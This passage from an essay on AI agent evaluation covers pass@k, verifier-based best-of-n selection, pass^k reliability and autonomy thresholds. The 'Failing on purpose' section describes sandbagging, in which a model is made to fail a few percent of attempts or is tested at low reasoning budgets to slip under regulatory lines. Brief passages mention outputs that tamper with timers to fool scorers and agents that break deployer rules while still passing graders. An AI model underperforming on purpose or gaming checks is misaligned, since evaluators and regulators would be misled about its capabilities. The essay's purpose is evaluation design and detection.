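The formula used earlier for one long run, in which the agent checks its own tries, also applies when a separate verifier accepts or rejects each attempt and the deployer uses a random one of those it accepts. To derive it, let t be the true-positive rate, f the false-positive rate and p the solve rate. For each attempt:

- a = tp is the chance that it is correct and accepted
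- s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all

The verifier accepts at least one of N independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s. Therefore

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to attempts by several different models.

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, its ceiling. For an agent with a solve rate of 10% and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts, ten attempts give these results:

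| Failures accepted (f) | Correct result | Wrong result | Nothing accepted | Ceiling on correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 6% | 35% | 91% |
| 5% | 51% | 26% | 23% | 67% |
| 20% | 32% | 64% | 4% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | under 1% | 10% |

Pass@10 is 65% in every row. If the verifier accepts 20% of failures, ten attempts bring the deployer's success rate within two points of its ceiling, so more attempts could add at most two points. In the last row, the verifier accepts good and bad attempts equally often, so the deployer's success rate equals the solve rate.

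If a verifier rejects some successes but never accepts failures, the deployer can compensate by running more attempts. If it accepts some failures, they limit the success rate, and more attempts cannot raise that limit. The limit is lowest on hard tasks, where failures greatly outnumber successes. For the limit to reach 90%, a verifier that accepts 90% of successes can accept at most 1.1% of failures if the solve rate is 10%, and 0.1% if the solve rate is 1%. Learned verifiers therefore help least on the tasks an agent rarely solves, which are also the tasks where pass@k and pass@1 differ most in relative terms.

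With only one attempt, the formula gives tp, which is lower than p. Iyengar found this drop in public data on a software agent and a learned verifier that estimates the chance that a patch is correct. Requiring an estimate of at least 50% cut the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to use instead. The verifier also rejected wrong patches, which doesn't raise the success rate but which a deployer might value.

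The formula applies to one task at a time, because t and f vary between tasks. The patch verifier in Iyengar's data was more lenient on easy issues. Estimating its error rates for each issue, instead of using one average, halved the error in forecasts of its success.

### What imperfect tests let through

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on short programming problems that come with two sets of tests. The original HumanEval and MBPP tests served as the verifier, and the larger sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ served as the grader. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

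The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's pass@1, so even with unlimited attempts they could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Iyengar reports a result that seems to show the opposite. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier finding measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model solves 5% of problems and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's false-positive rates, 22% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the weak model writes many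 more wrong programs.

Evaluators therefore cannot measure a verifier's error rates on one model and assume they hold for another. Iyengar saw the same pattern with reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Evaluators cannot make this adjustment to pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold.

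Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for wrong results by giving a correct program a value of 1, subtracting a penalty c for a wrong program that passed, and giving 0 if no program passed. On any one task, using the verifier's choice is worthwhile only if the share of accepted attempts that are correct exceeds c/(1 + c). If the penalty is four times the value of a correct program, the share must exceed 80%. With that penalty and a solve rate of 10%, a deployer would do better to discard the results than to use the verifier that accepts 5% of failures.

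At the same penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing were free. The number was small because the models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

### Choosing the highest score

Many systems have no threshold and simply submit the attempt with the highest score. Their success depends on the attempts at the very top of the score range. Iyengar gives the formula for scores without ties:

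success = N × p × the average of H(y)^(N − 1),

where y is the score of a correct attempt and H(y) is the share of all attempts that score lower. For two attempts this reduces to the earlier formula p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the chance that a correct attempt outscores a wrong one at the same task.

Choosing the highest-scoring attempt can become less reliable on a task as attempts are added, unlike accept-or-reject selection. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, but another 1% are fakes that always score higher than correct ones, such as programs that tamper with a timer. The deployer gets a correct result only if at least one attempt is correct and none is a fake, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N for N attempts. This probability is 59% with 10 attempts and 72% with 20, but 37% with 100 and 5% with 300.

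*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a decline of this kind for two 7-billion-parameter models. With few samples, using verifiers to decide which lines of reasoning to pursue worked better than plain repeated sampling. The advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually the guided search did worse.

Researchers have not settled which method is better in practice. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the success of either method on a task depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It finds accept-or-reject better when both methods use the same amount of computation, and experiments on mathematics problems support this. On software issues, however, Iyengar found that choosing the highest score beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points with 16 attempts.

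This may be because Iyengar gave both methods the same number of attempts, whereas a deployer using a threshold can stop at the first accepted attempt and skip the rest. In a separate test on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget at about the same success rate.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote of several judges lowers the false-positive rate less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges often accept the same wrong answers. With independent errors, a majority of nine judges that each accepted 20% of failures would accept only 2%. But Bay and Yearick cite a measurement across nine judge models in which the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent ones.

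Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of those answers.

Adding judges can even lower the ceiling. Write T₁ and F₁ for the shares of correct and wrong attempts that one judge accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ for the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. The ceiling depends on the ratio of wrong to correct acceptances, so k judges lower it if

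Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of the wrong answers are more plausible than the rest. Each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any of these and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while the majority of a very large panel accepts all the more plausible ones, or 60%. Suppose also that every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so the panel accepts the same correct answers as one judge. At a solve rate of 40%, the ceiling then falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

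Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing the verdict from one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict from nine calls. On the mathematics suite MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. That meets the condition, but success changed by only 0.3 points at most. On GPQA, a suite of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts. Paying for extra judges was therefore useful on GPQA but not on MATH-500, and a deployer could learn this only by testing the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

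### Giving better judges more weight

Another option is to rely more on the accurate verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that combines 33 reward models and judges. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer each question 100 times, on four suites of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The figures below are averages over the suites:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
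|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between one attempt and pass@100, while the unweighted average of reward models closed almost none of it. With Weaver, an ordinary model also scored slightly higher than o3-mini, a reasoning model of the time, which scored 86.7% on a single attempt.

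Weaver estimates the verifiers' accuracy mainly from how often they agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, frequent agreement is a sign that both are accurate. Weaver compares every pair to work out a weight for each verifier, and needs correct answers for only 1% of the questions. Judges often share mistakes, so the assumption of independence is doubtful, but the weights still worked much better than a plain average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by the observed share of correct answers and fitting separate weights to each group, but a deployer could only estimate that share.

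Two results suggest that Weaver may be a poor choice in some setups, even though it does well in others. It struggled on AIMO 2024, a harder suite where few of the candidate answers were correct, as the ceiling formula would predict. And when Iyengar used Weaver's scores to choose among answers by the older Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, lower than with a single call to a judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but the two GPQA figures are not directly comparable because both the questions and the models that answered them differed.

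More checking can still help. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found sustained gains from simply having a model sample many answers and check them itself. This method lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The plateaus that Brown and colleagues found are therefore limits of particular selectors, and a deployer who does more verification may reach a higher plateau.

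### Verifiers for software agents

An attempt by a software agent can run to hundreds of steps, which makes it harder to judge than a short answer. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to predict from the record of an attempt whether it had fixed the issue, and tested the model on 43,445 attempts at issues it had not seen. Before training, the model accepted about 85% of both the successes and the failures, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. After training, it still accepted 85% of the successes but only 36% of the failures.

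About two thirds of the test attempts succeeded, so an accepted attempt was correct 82% of the time. With the same error rates, the ceiling for an agent with a 10% solve rate would be 21%. The false-positive rate ranged from 23% to 48% across the collections the issues came from, even though a single agent made all the attempts.

*SWE-World* (2026) compares three learned verifiers on eight attempts per issue by the same agent, on SWE-bench Verified:

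| Selection | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.0% |
| Best of 8, R2E-Gym verifier | 59.4% |
| Best of 8, OpenHands verifier | 59.6% |
| Best of 8, *SWE-World*'s own verifier | 68.2% |

The R2E-Gym verifier gained little after about five attempts. *SWE-World*'s verifier, which reasons about an attempt before scoring it, was still improving at eight.

Deployers can also improve an ordinary judge without training it. On Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, judges that give each attempt a whole-number score produce a tie 27% of the time. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average over all the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. With 20 score levels instead of one, the judge ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. This accuracy is A in the two-attempt formula.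 At a solve rate of 50%, the judge's pick would be correct 64% of the time, roughly halfway between the 50% of a single attempt and the 75% of pass@2.

Part of a verifier's apparent skill can come from recognizing easy tasks, as with agents' confidence in their own work. In Iyengar's software data, the chance that a successful attempt outscored a failed one was 0.79 when attempts at all issues were pooled, but 0.75 when both attempts were at the same issue.

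The best way to use a verifier also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates solve rates and verifier errors from a small set of graded attempts and picks the setup with the highest predicted success. For the software agent, it chose no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. On every suite tested, the best version of SPLIT for that suite came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one suite. SPLIT needs graded attempts that resemble the real work. If nobody can grade any attempts, a deployer can't measure the verifier's error rates and has no good reason to trust its choice.

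### Whose verifier the test should use

Best-of-n has a clear advantage over pass@k as a measure of autonomy because it describes a system that someone can build and use. If a developer supplies the agent and the verifier together, the system returns one result, and no person needs the expertise to choose among the attempts.

The main objection is that the score depends on the verifier as well as the model. With the same attempts, the agent in *SWE-World* would fall below a 65% autonomy line using either of the two older verifiers and above it using the new one. A model could therefore cross the line months after its release because another company published a better verifier, and if the model's weights are public, its developer might not know.

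This does not rule out the criterion. A single attempt also depends on more than the model, as the large differences between versions of the surrounding software showed. But a rule based on best-of-n must name the verifier, the threshold and the number of attempts, and the right verifier depends on what the rule is for:

- To judge a product, use the verifier that comes with it, at the setting customers get.
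- To compare models, use one public verifier and reset its threshold for each model, since a fixed threshold may accept more failures from stronger models.
- To judge danger, use the best verifier that a malicious user could obtain.

The last case needs the most care, because a weak verifier makes a dangerous model look safe. If testers can't find a strong verifier but suspect that one exists or that the malicious user is an expert, pass@k is the safer figure.

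Developers should not be free to choose the verifier. A developer that wants to avoid the duties that apply above an autonomy threshold could pick a poor verifier, and one that wants to advertise its agent could train a verifier on tasks much like those in the test. An independent evaluator can prevent both by choosing the verifier on separate practice tasks and keeping the test tasks secret.

Evaluators should also keep the attempts, because a regulator with a fixed pool of them could test each new verifier without running the agent again. *SWE-World* and *LatentSift* both compare verifiers on such a pool, and *LatentSift* averages over 200 random draws from its pool to reduce noise. The published result should include pass@1, pass@k and the share of tasks on which the verifier accepted a wrong attempt, because two systems with the same success rate can differ greatly in how often they deliver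 wrong results.

### Products that make several attempts by default

If a product answers each request by running eight attempts and choosing one, the user sees only one result, so the product's pass@1 is the underlying model's best-of-8. Suppose the model has a 50% solve rate and the verifier accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. The model alone falls below a 60% autonomy threshold, but the product delivers a correct result 82% of the time. Evaluators should therefore test the product as sold and count each request as one attempt. Reporting the product's pass@10 would credit it with the best of 80 runs.

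The number of runs doesn't show how much selection took place, because a verifier can also select within a run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares choosing among complete runs with choosing among possible actions at each step of a single run. In another version, the agent can call the verifier as a tool. An agent whose verifier helps it choose among several actions at every step still makes only one attempt by the usual count.

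Limiting the number of attempts raises a similar problem for teams of agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 12 long tasks on which a verifier can score every attempt. On ten of them, ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 agents working separately. A limit of ten attempts would allow the teams but not the separate agents, even though both use 100 agents.

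Limiting total computing makes the comparison between these designs fairer, provided the limit includes the verifier. Verification can use more computing than the attempts themselves. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating a majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computing per question. But they also trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores, and it kept 98.7% of the accuracy while cutting the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%. Once someone has trained a small verifier for a kind of task, checking uses so little computing that the limit mainly restricts the number of attempts.

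## Requiring success on every attempt

Many deployers have no verifier and don't want one, because they delegate work so that nobody has to look at each result. They need an agent that gets the same job right every time. Pass^k measures this as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is a good basis for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with repetitive work, but a bad one for deciding whether an agent is dangerous, because one success can be enough to do harm.

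### Why τ-bench asks for repeated success

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a shop or an airline, unlike a programmer with unit tests, cannot use extra attempts to find a good result. Its agent may have millions of conversations, but each customer has only one. Yao and colleagues therefore left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again.

In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange two items from an order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, and its policy requires the agent to identify every item to be exchanged first. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, so the customer could no longer exchange the other.

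To measure pass^k, τ-bench repeats a conversation with the same customer, request and starting database, so only the wording changes. Pass^8 is therefore the chance that an agent correctly serves eight customers in a row who want the same thing but ask for it differently. These variations in the conversation lowered GPT-4o's score from 61% on one attempt to about 25% when all eight had to succeed.

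### Counting the repetitions nobody checks

In practice, k is the number of times an agent repeats a task between checks. If a supervisor reviews the agent's work after every 20 refunds of the same kind, pass^20 is the chance that all 20 are correct. A deployer who plans to check once a month may need a k in the thousands.

| Solve rate | No failure in 8 attempts | No failure in 20 | No failure in 100 |
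|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent with a 90% solve rate, which would be a very good score on most suites, has less than an even chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts. For an even chance of succeeding on all of 20, it needs a solve rate of at least 0.5^(1/20), or 96.6%. In general, an even chance of succeeding on all k attempts allows a failure rate of about 0.69/k, so doubling the number of unchecked repetitions halves the failure rate the deployer can accept.

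People would find this standard hard to meet too. A clerk who handles 95% of cases correctly has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

### Repeating one task or working through a mixed queue

Pass^k for a suite is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. But a service desk usually gets a mixture of requests. If these arrive at random from the same population as the suite, each succeeds with probability pass@1, and k in a row all succeed with probability (pass@1)^k. For GPT-4o on retail requests, the chance of eight successes in a row is just under 2% for such a mixture, compared with 25% for eight repeats of one request.

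A mixed queue is therefore harder to get through than pass^k suggests. Two agents with the same pass@1 would do equally well on it, even if their pass^k scores were far apart.

The difference in pass^k matters when the deployer can choose which tasks to delegate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent is far easier to manage if it always succeeds on the same tasks. A deployer can find out which business tasks GPT-6 Astra solves every time, delegate those and keep the rest. Kimi-K3 has a nearly equal pass@1, but far fewer tasks are safe to delegate to it.

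The deployer also needs to know how often each task comes up. A suite normally counts every task once, while a business may get one request thousands of times and another once a year. Reliability engineers call this distribution of demands an operational profile, and the classical definition of reliability depends on it. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents don't have a fixed profile, because they can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A pass^k score is easiest to interpret for a narrow job whose requests the deployer can count.

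### How far scores fall

Agents lose a large part of their score on professional software work when every attempt has to succeed. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, tested agents on 284 tasks: answering questions about how a codebase behaves, writing tests, and restructuring code. Each agent made three attempts at each task. Scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. The drop from pass@1 was smaller but still large:

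| Model and surrounding software | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in a minimal setup | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, raised GPT-5.4's average by 5.5 points over the minimal setup but its pass^3 by only 0.3. Almost all of the gain came on tasks that the agent still failed at least once. For unattended work, the averages also understate the difference between the two Claude models, which is 3 points on one attempt but 8.5 points when all three attempts must succeed.

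Some of the drop may come from the grader, which relies partly on a language model working through a checklist. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded 30 answers five times each, the model gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 checklist items. Even rare errors matter, though, because an answer must satisfy every mandatory item and pass^k requires every attempt to pass. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of correct attempts would limit even a perfect agent to a pass^20 of 82%.

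Minor technical problems can also lower pass^k more than they lower the other measures. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three attempts at each of up to 300 tasks involving office services, images and video, or professional advice. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average score. When the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail temporarily, pass@3 stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points.

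A fall in the solve rate from 95% to 85% would have that effect. Pass@3 would stay above 99%, while pass^3 would drop from 86% to 61%. This may also explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with faulty tools. They divided the average success rate with faults by the rate without them, so the same fall would give a respectable score of 0.89.

### Easy questions, asked again

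Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 prompts. In one, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions, and the strictest score, family pass^4, requires consistent success across repeated runs and related questions.

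The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, so the failures are not confined to old or small models.

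The exam probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text might do better. The questions also require a single reply without tools, so the model has no chance to check its work. Still, the exam shows that a model can be capable of answering every family of questions but not do so reliably.

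### Measuring consistency apart from success

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate consistency from ability. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 where the model allowed it, and scored each task as

outcome consistency = (2q − 1)²,

where q is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

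Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs vary more. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but carry them out in different orders. On GAIA, the suite of general-assistant tasks, the amount of computing they used also varied widely between runs of the same task.

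Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases in the study. An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The group also reports on its website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that the gap between pass@k and pass^k was substantial for all models.

The slow rise in the reliability score is weaker evidence against unattended use than it seems, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. If an agent's solve rate on a task rises from 10% to 70%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0.16, although its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 34%. Some of small models' consistency may likewise come from tasks they never solve. Pass^k cannot fall when solve rates rise, so it is a better measure of whether agents are becoming fit to work unchecked.

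### How many runs it takes to prove reliability

A few flawless runs prove very little. If an agent's solve rate is p, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability p^n. To show with 95% confidence that the solve rate is at least some value p₀, a tester needs enough flawless runs that an agent just below p₀ would have had no more than a 5% chance of producing them:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(p₀)

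| Solve rate to prove | Flawless runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, a tester needs about 4.3 × k flawless runs to show that an agent has at least an even chance of succeeding k times in a row on a given task (a pass^k of at least 50%). That is 35 runs for k = 8 and 87 for k = 20.

Most studies make far fewer attempts per task. Three successes in three runs, as in SWE Atlas, show with 95% confidence only that the agent's solve rate on that task is at least 37%. That lower bound rises to 55% for five out of five and to only 86% for twenty out of twenty. These studies can estimate the average pass^3 of a whole suite reasonably well, but they can't show that any particular task is safe to delegate.

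A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a solve rate of 99.9%, which has one-tenth of the failures the 99% standard allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The tester can reduce this risk by increasing the number of runs to 473 and allowing one failure. Passing still shows a solve rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, and the better agent passes 92% of the time.

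The cost of repeated runs depends on the task. In 2024, a τ-bench retail conversation with GPT-4o cost $0.61, including the simulated customer, so 299 runs would have cost about $180 for one task and $21,000 for all 115. GPT-5.4 costs about $1.90 per attempt at a SWE Atlas question or test-writing task, or $570 for 299 runs. Those sums are small for a company that plans to automate thousands of conversations a day. But METR's protocol would allow a computing budget of $1,600 per attempt at a task that takes a person eight hours, so 299 runs could cost up to $478,000.

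A deployer whose queue contains different kinds of requests can spend less on testing by accepting a weaker guarantee. If 299 randomly drawn requests, run once each, all succeed, the deployer can be 95% confident that the average solve rate over the whole queue is at least 99%. Some rare request could still fail every time.

Real work can also supply the runs. A company could check everything its agent does at first, then check less once it has seen enough consecutive successes. Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose that an agent meet minimum standards of consistency and safety before it moves from a pilot into production. But the count of successes has to restart after a significant change. They point out that companies move databases, change data formats and update tools, and that an agent that was reliable before such a change may not be afterwards.

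No practical number of test runs can show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Proving that by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation also relies on evidence about the design, and its software standards require deterministic behaviour and extensive testing. Much less evidence of this kind exists for agents built on language models, so a deployer should limit the damage an agent can do instead of trusting a long run of successes.

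### Unreliable agents can still be dangerous

The most serious objection to using pass^k as the threshold for autonomy is that dangerous autonomy doesn't require consistency. The agent described earlier that breaks into a system on 10% of its attempts has a pass^10 of one in ten billion. If agents counted as autonomous only once their pass^10 reached 50%, this one wouldn't qualify until its solve rate reached 93%. An attacker who could make ten attempts would find it useful at a much lower solve rate.

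Some harmful plans do need consistency. If a plan has 50 steps and any failure ends it, the agent needs a 98.6% chance of success at each step to have an even chance of finishing. But testers can run the whole plan as one task and report pass@1, which also reflects the agent's ability to notice and repeat failed steps.

So pass^k is unsuitable for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. Its proper use is deciding whether an agent may work unsupervised, where the concern is ordinary failure and a low score rightly counts against the agent.

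Even there, a high score is enough only under conditions like those of the test. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five rewordings of each instruction, all with the same meaning, and found that some models did markedly worse on them. They also warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. An agent that reliably completes its tasks by breaking the deployer's rules could have a perfect pass^k if the grader checks only the result.

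### Choosing k

Another complaint is that the choice of k is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues reported results up to k = 8, Kelly and colleagues used 4, and the SWE Atlas and *Claw-Eval* studies used 3. Larger values require more test runs, and none of these numbers corresponds to a real supervisor's schedule.

The value of k can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks in a suite and never solves the others, while a second has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. When all k attempts must succeed, the second agent leads by 51% to 50% at k = 3, trails by 41% to 50% at k = 4, and scores about 1% at k = 20.

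A deployer can avoid an arbitrary choice by starting from the job's requirements. If someone will review the work after every 20 cases, and the deployer wants a 90% chance that all 20 are right, each task needs a solve rate of at least 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. The deployer can then calculate the share of tasks that meet that standard, weighted by how often each comes up. The acceptable chance of failure should depend on how much harm a failure would do. For example, a company might accept one badly worded reply in 20 but not one payment in 20 to the wrong account.

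A general-purpose test isn't tied to a single job that would determine k. Its designers can instead publish the number of successes on each task, so readers can compute pass^k for any k up to the number of runs. Someone writing an autonomy threshold into a law or policy still has to pick k, but this is no more arbitrary than choosing a 50% or 80% success rate for a time horizon.

### Failing on purpose

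If crossing an autonomy line brings duties or limits, a developer may want its model to score below it. Pass^k makes this easy because a few failures are enough. Suppose a model has a solve rate of 99% on every task and the line is at 50%:

| Criterion | Solve rate that reaches the line | Share of successes the developer must spoil to get below it |
|---|---|---|
| pass@10 | 6.7% | 93% |
| pass@1 | 50% | 49% |
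| pass^10 | 93.3% | 6% |
| pass^20 | 96.6% | 2% |

The developer would have to ruin the product to stay below a threshold based on pass@10, but could stay below one based on pass^20 by making the model stop at random in 3% of attempts. Most customers would hardly notice. If the model told them it had stopped, they could run it again and lose only a little time.

A developer might be able to keep a model below the threshold without planting any failures, by submitting it for testing with a low reasoning budget that customers could raise later. Ye and colleagues found that moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on office-service tasks by 23.6 points, but GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7.

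Testers can partly guard against this by choosing the settings themselves, reading the records of failed attempts, and comparing failure rates on easy and hard tasks. Genuine failures usually become more common as tasks get harder, so a model that fails 3% of the time on everything, including trivial requests, would look suspicious. But a careful developer could concentrate the failures on hard tasks, and telling a deliberate 3% failure rate from a genuine one would take a great many runs. It is safer not to use pass^k for a threshold that developers want to stay below.

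When crossing the line allows an agent to run unattended, developers have the opposite incentive, to raise pass^k. They could do this without improving the agent by removing the randomness between runs. Suppose an agent solves each task 80% of the time. If the developer fixes all the random choices in advance, the agent will do the same thing on every run, so it will solve the same tasks each time, about 80% of them. Its pass^20 rises from 1% to about 80%, while its pass@1 stays the same.

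That improvement would mostly disappear in real use, where customers word their requests differently and the data changes daily. Testers can prevent the trick by varying the wording and data between attempts. τ-bench does some of this through its simulated customer, and the related questions in *Humanity's First Exam* serve a similar purpose. Rabanser and colleagues caution more generally that developers who optimize for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

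### Different failures with the same score

Pass^k can give the same score to an agent that is nearly always right and one that is always wrong. If one agent solves a task in 19 of 20 attempts and another in none, the estimate of pass^20 is zero for both. The Princeton formula has the opposite fault, since it ranks the agent that always fails above the one that nearly always succeeds:

| Successes in 20 runs | pass@1 | pass^20 (estimate) | Outcome consistency |
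|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 19 | 95% | 0% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The zeros are defensible for a deployer who wants 20 unchecked successes, because neither agent has shown it can deliver them. They are less helpful in deciding what to do next. A single trial will usually expose the agent that always fails, and the deployer can give that task to someone else. The agent that succeeds 95% of the time may need only a simple check or a second attempt. Its unreliability is also harder to detect, since a deployer who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing no failures.

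Inconsistency can be a failing in itself. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases and denies it in two. Treating customers in the same position differently could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

Pass^k also doesn't measure how severe each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. If their solve rates match on every task, their pass^k is identical.

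The same problem arises when an agent asks for help. τ-bench lets agents transfer a customer to a person, but it counts an unnecessary transfer as a failure if the request called for a change to the database. Suppose an agent handles 90% of requests correctly, passes 9% to a person and gets 1% wrong. Its pass^8 is 43%, but its chance of making no mistakes in eight requests is 0.99^8, or 92%. A company with staff available to take the transferred cases could reasonably let this agent work unsupervised. A test for such a company should count transfers separately and require only that every attempt be free of mistakes.

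## How developers' and governments' thresholds count attempts

In May 2024 Anthropic published test results for Claude 3 Opus and compared them with a "yellow line" for autonomy. A model would reach the line with a success rate of at least 50% on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. It passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, so the score was a pass@10.

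Half of five is two and a half, so a model had to pass three tasks. Suppose its solve rate is 10% on every task. It passes each one with probability q = 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and passes at least three of the five with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵,

which is 77%. With one attempt per task, the same model would pass three tasks less than 1% of the time.

| Solve rate on every task | Passes a given task | Crosses the line | Would cross it with one attempt per task |
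|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

A model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of crossing the threshold. Someone who knew only that the threshold was a "50% success rate" could assume that a model at the threshold completes half of its work, when it might fail 14 times out of 15.

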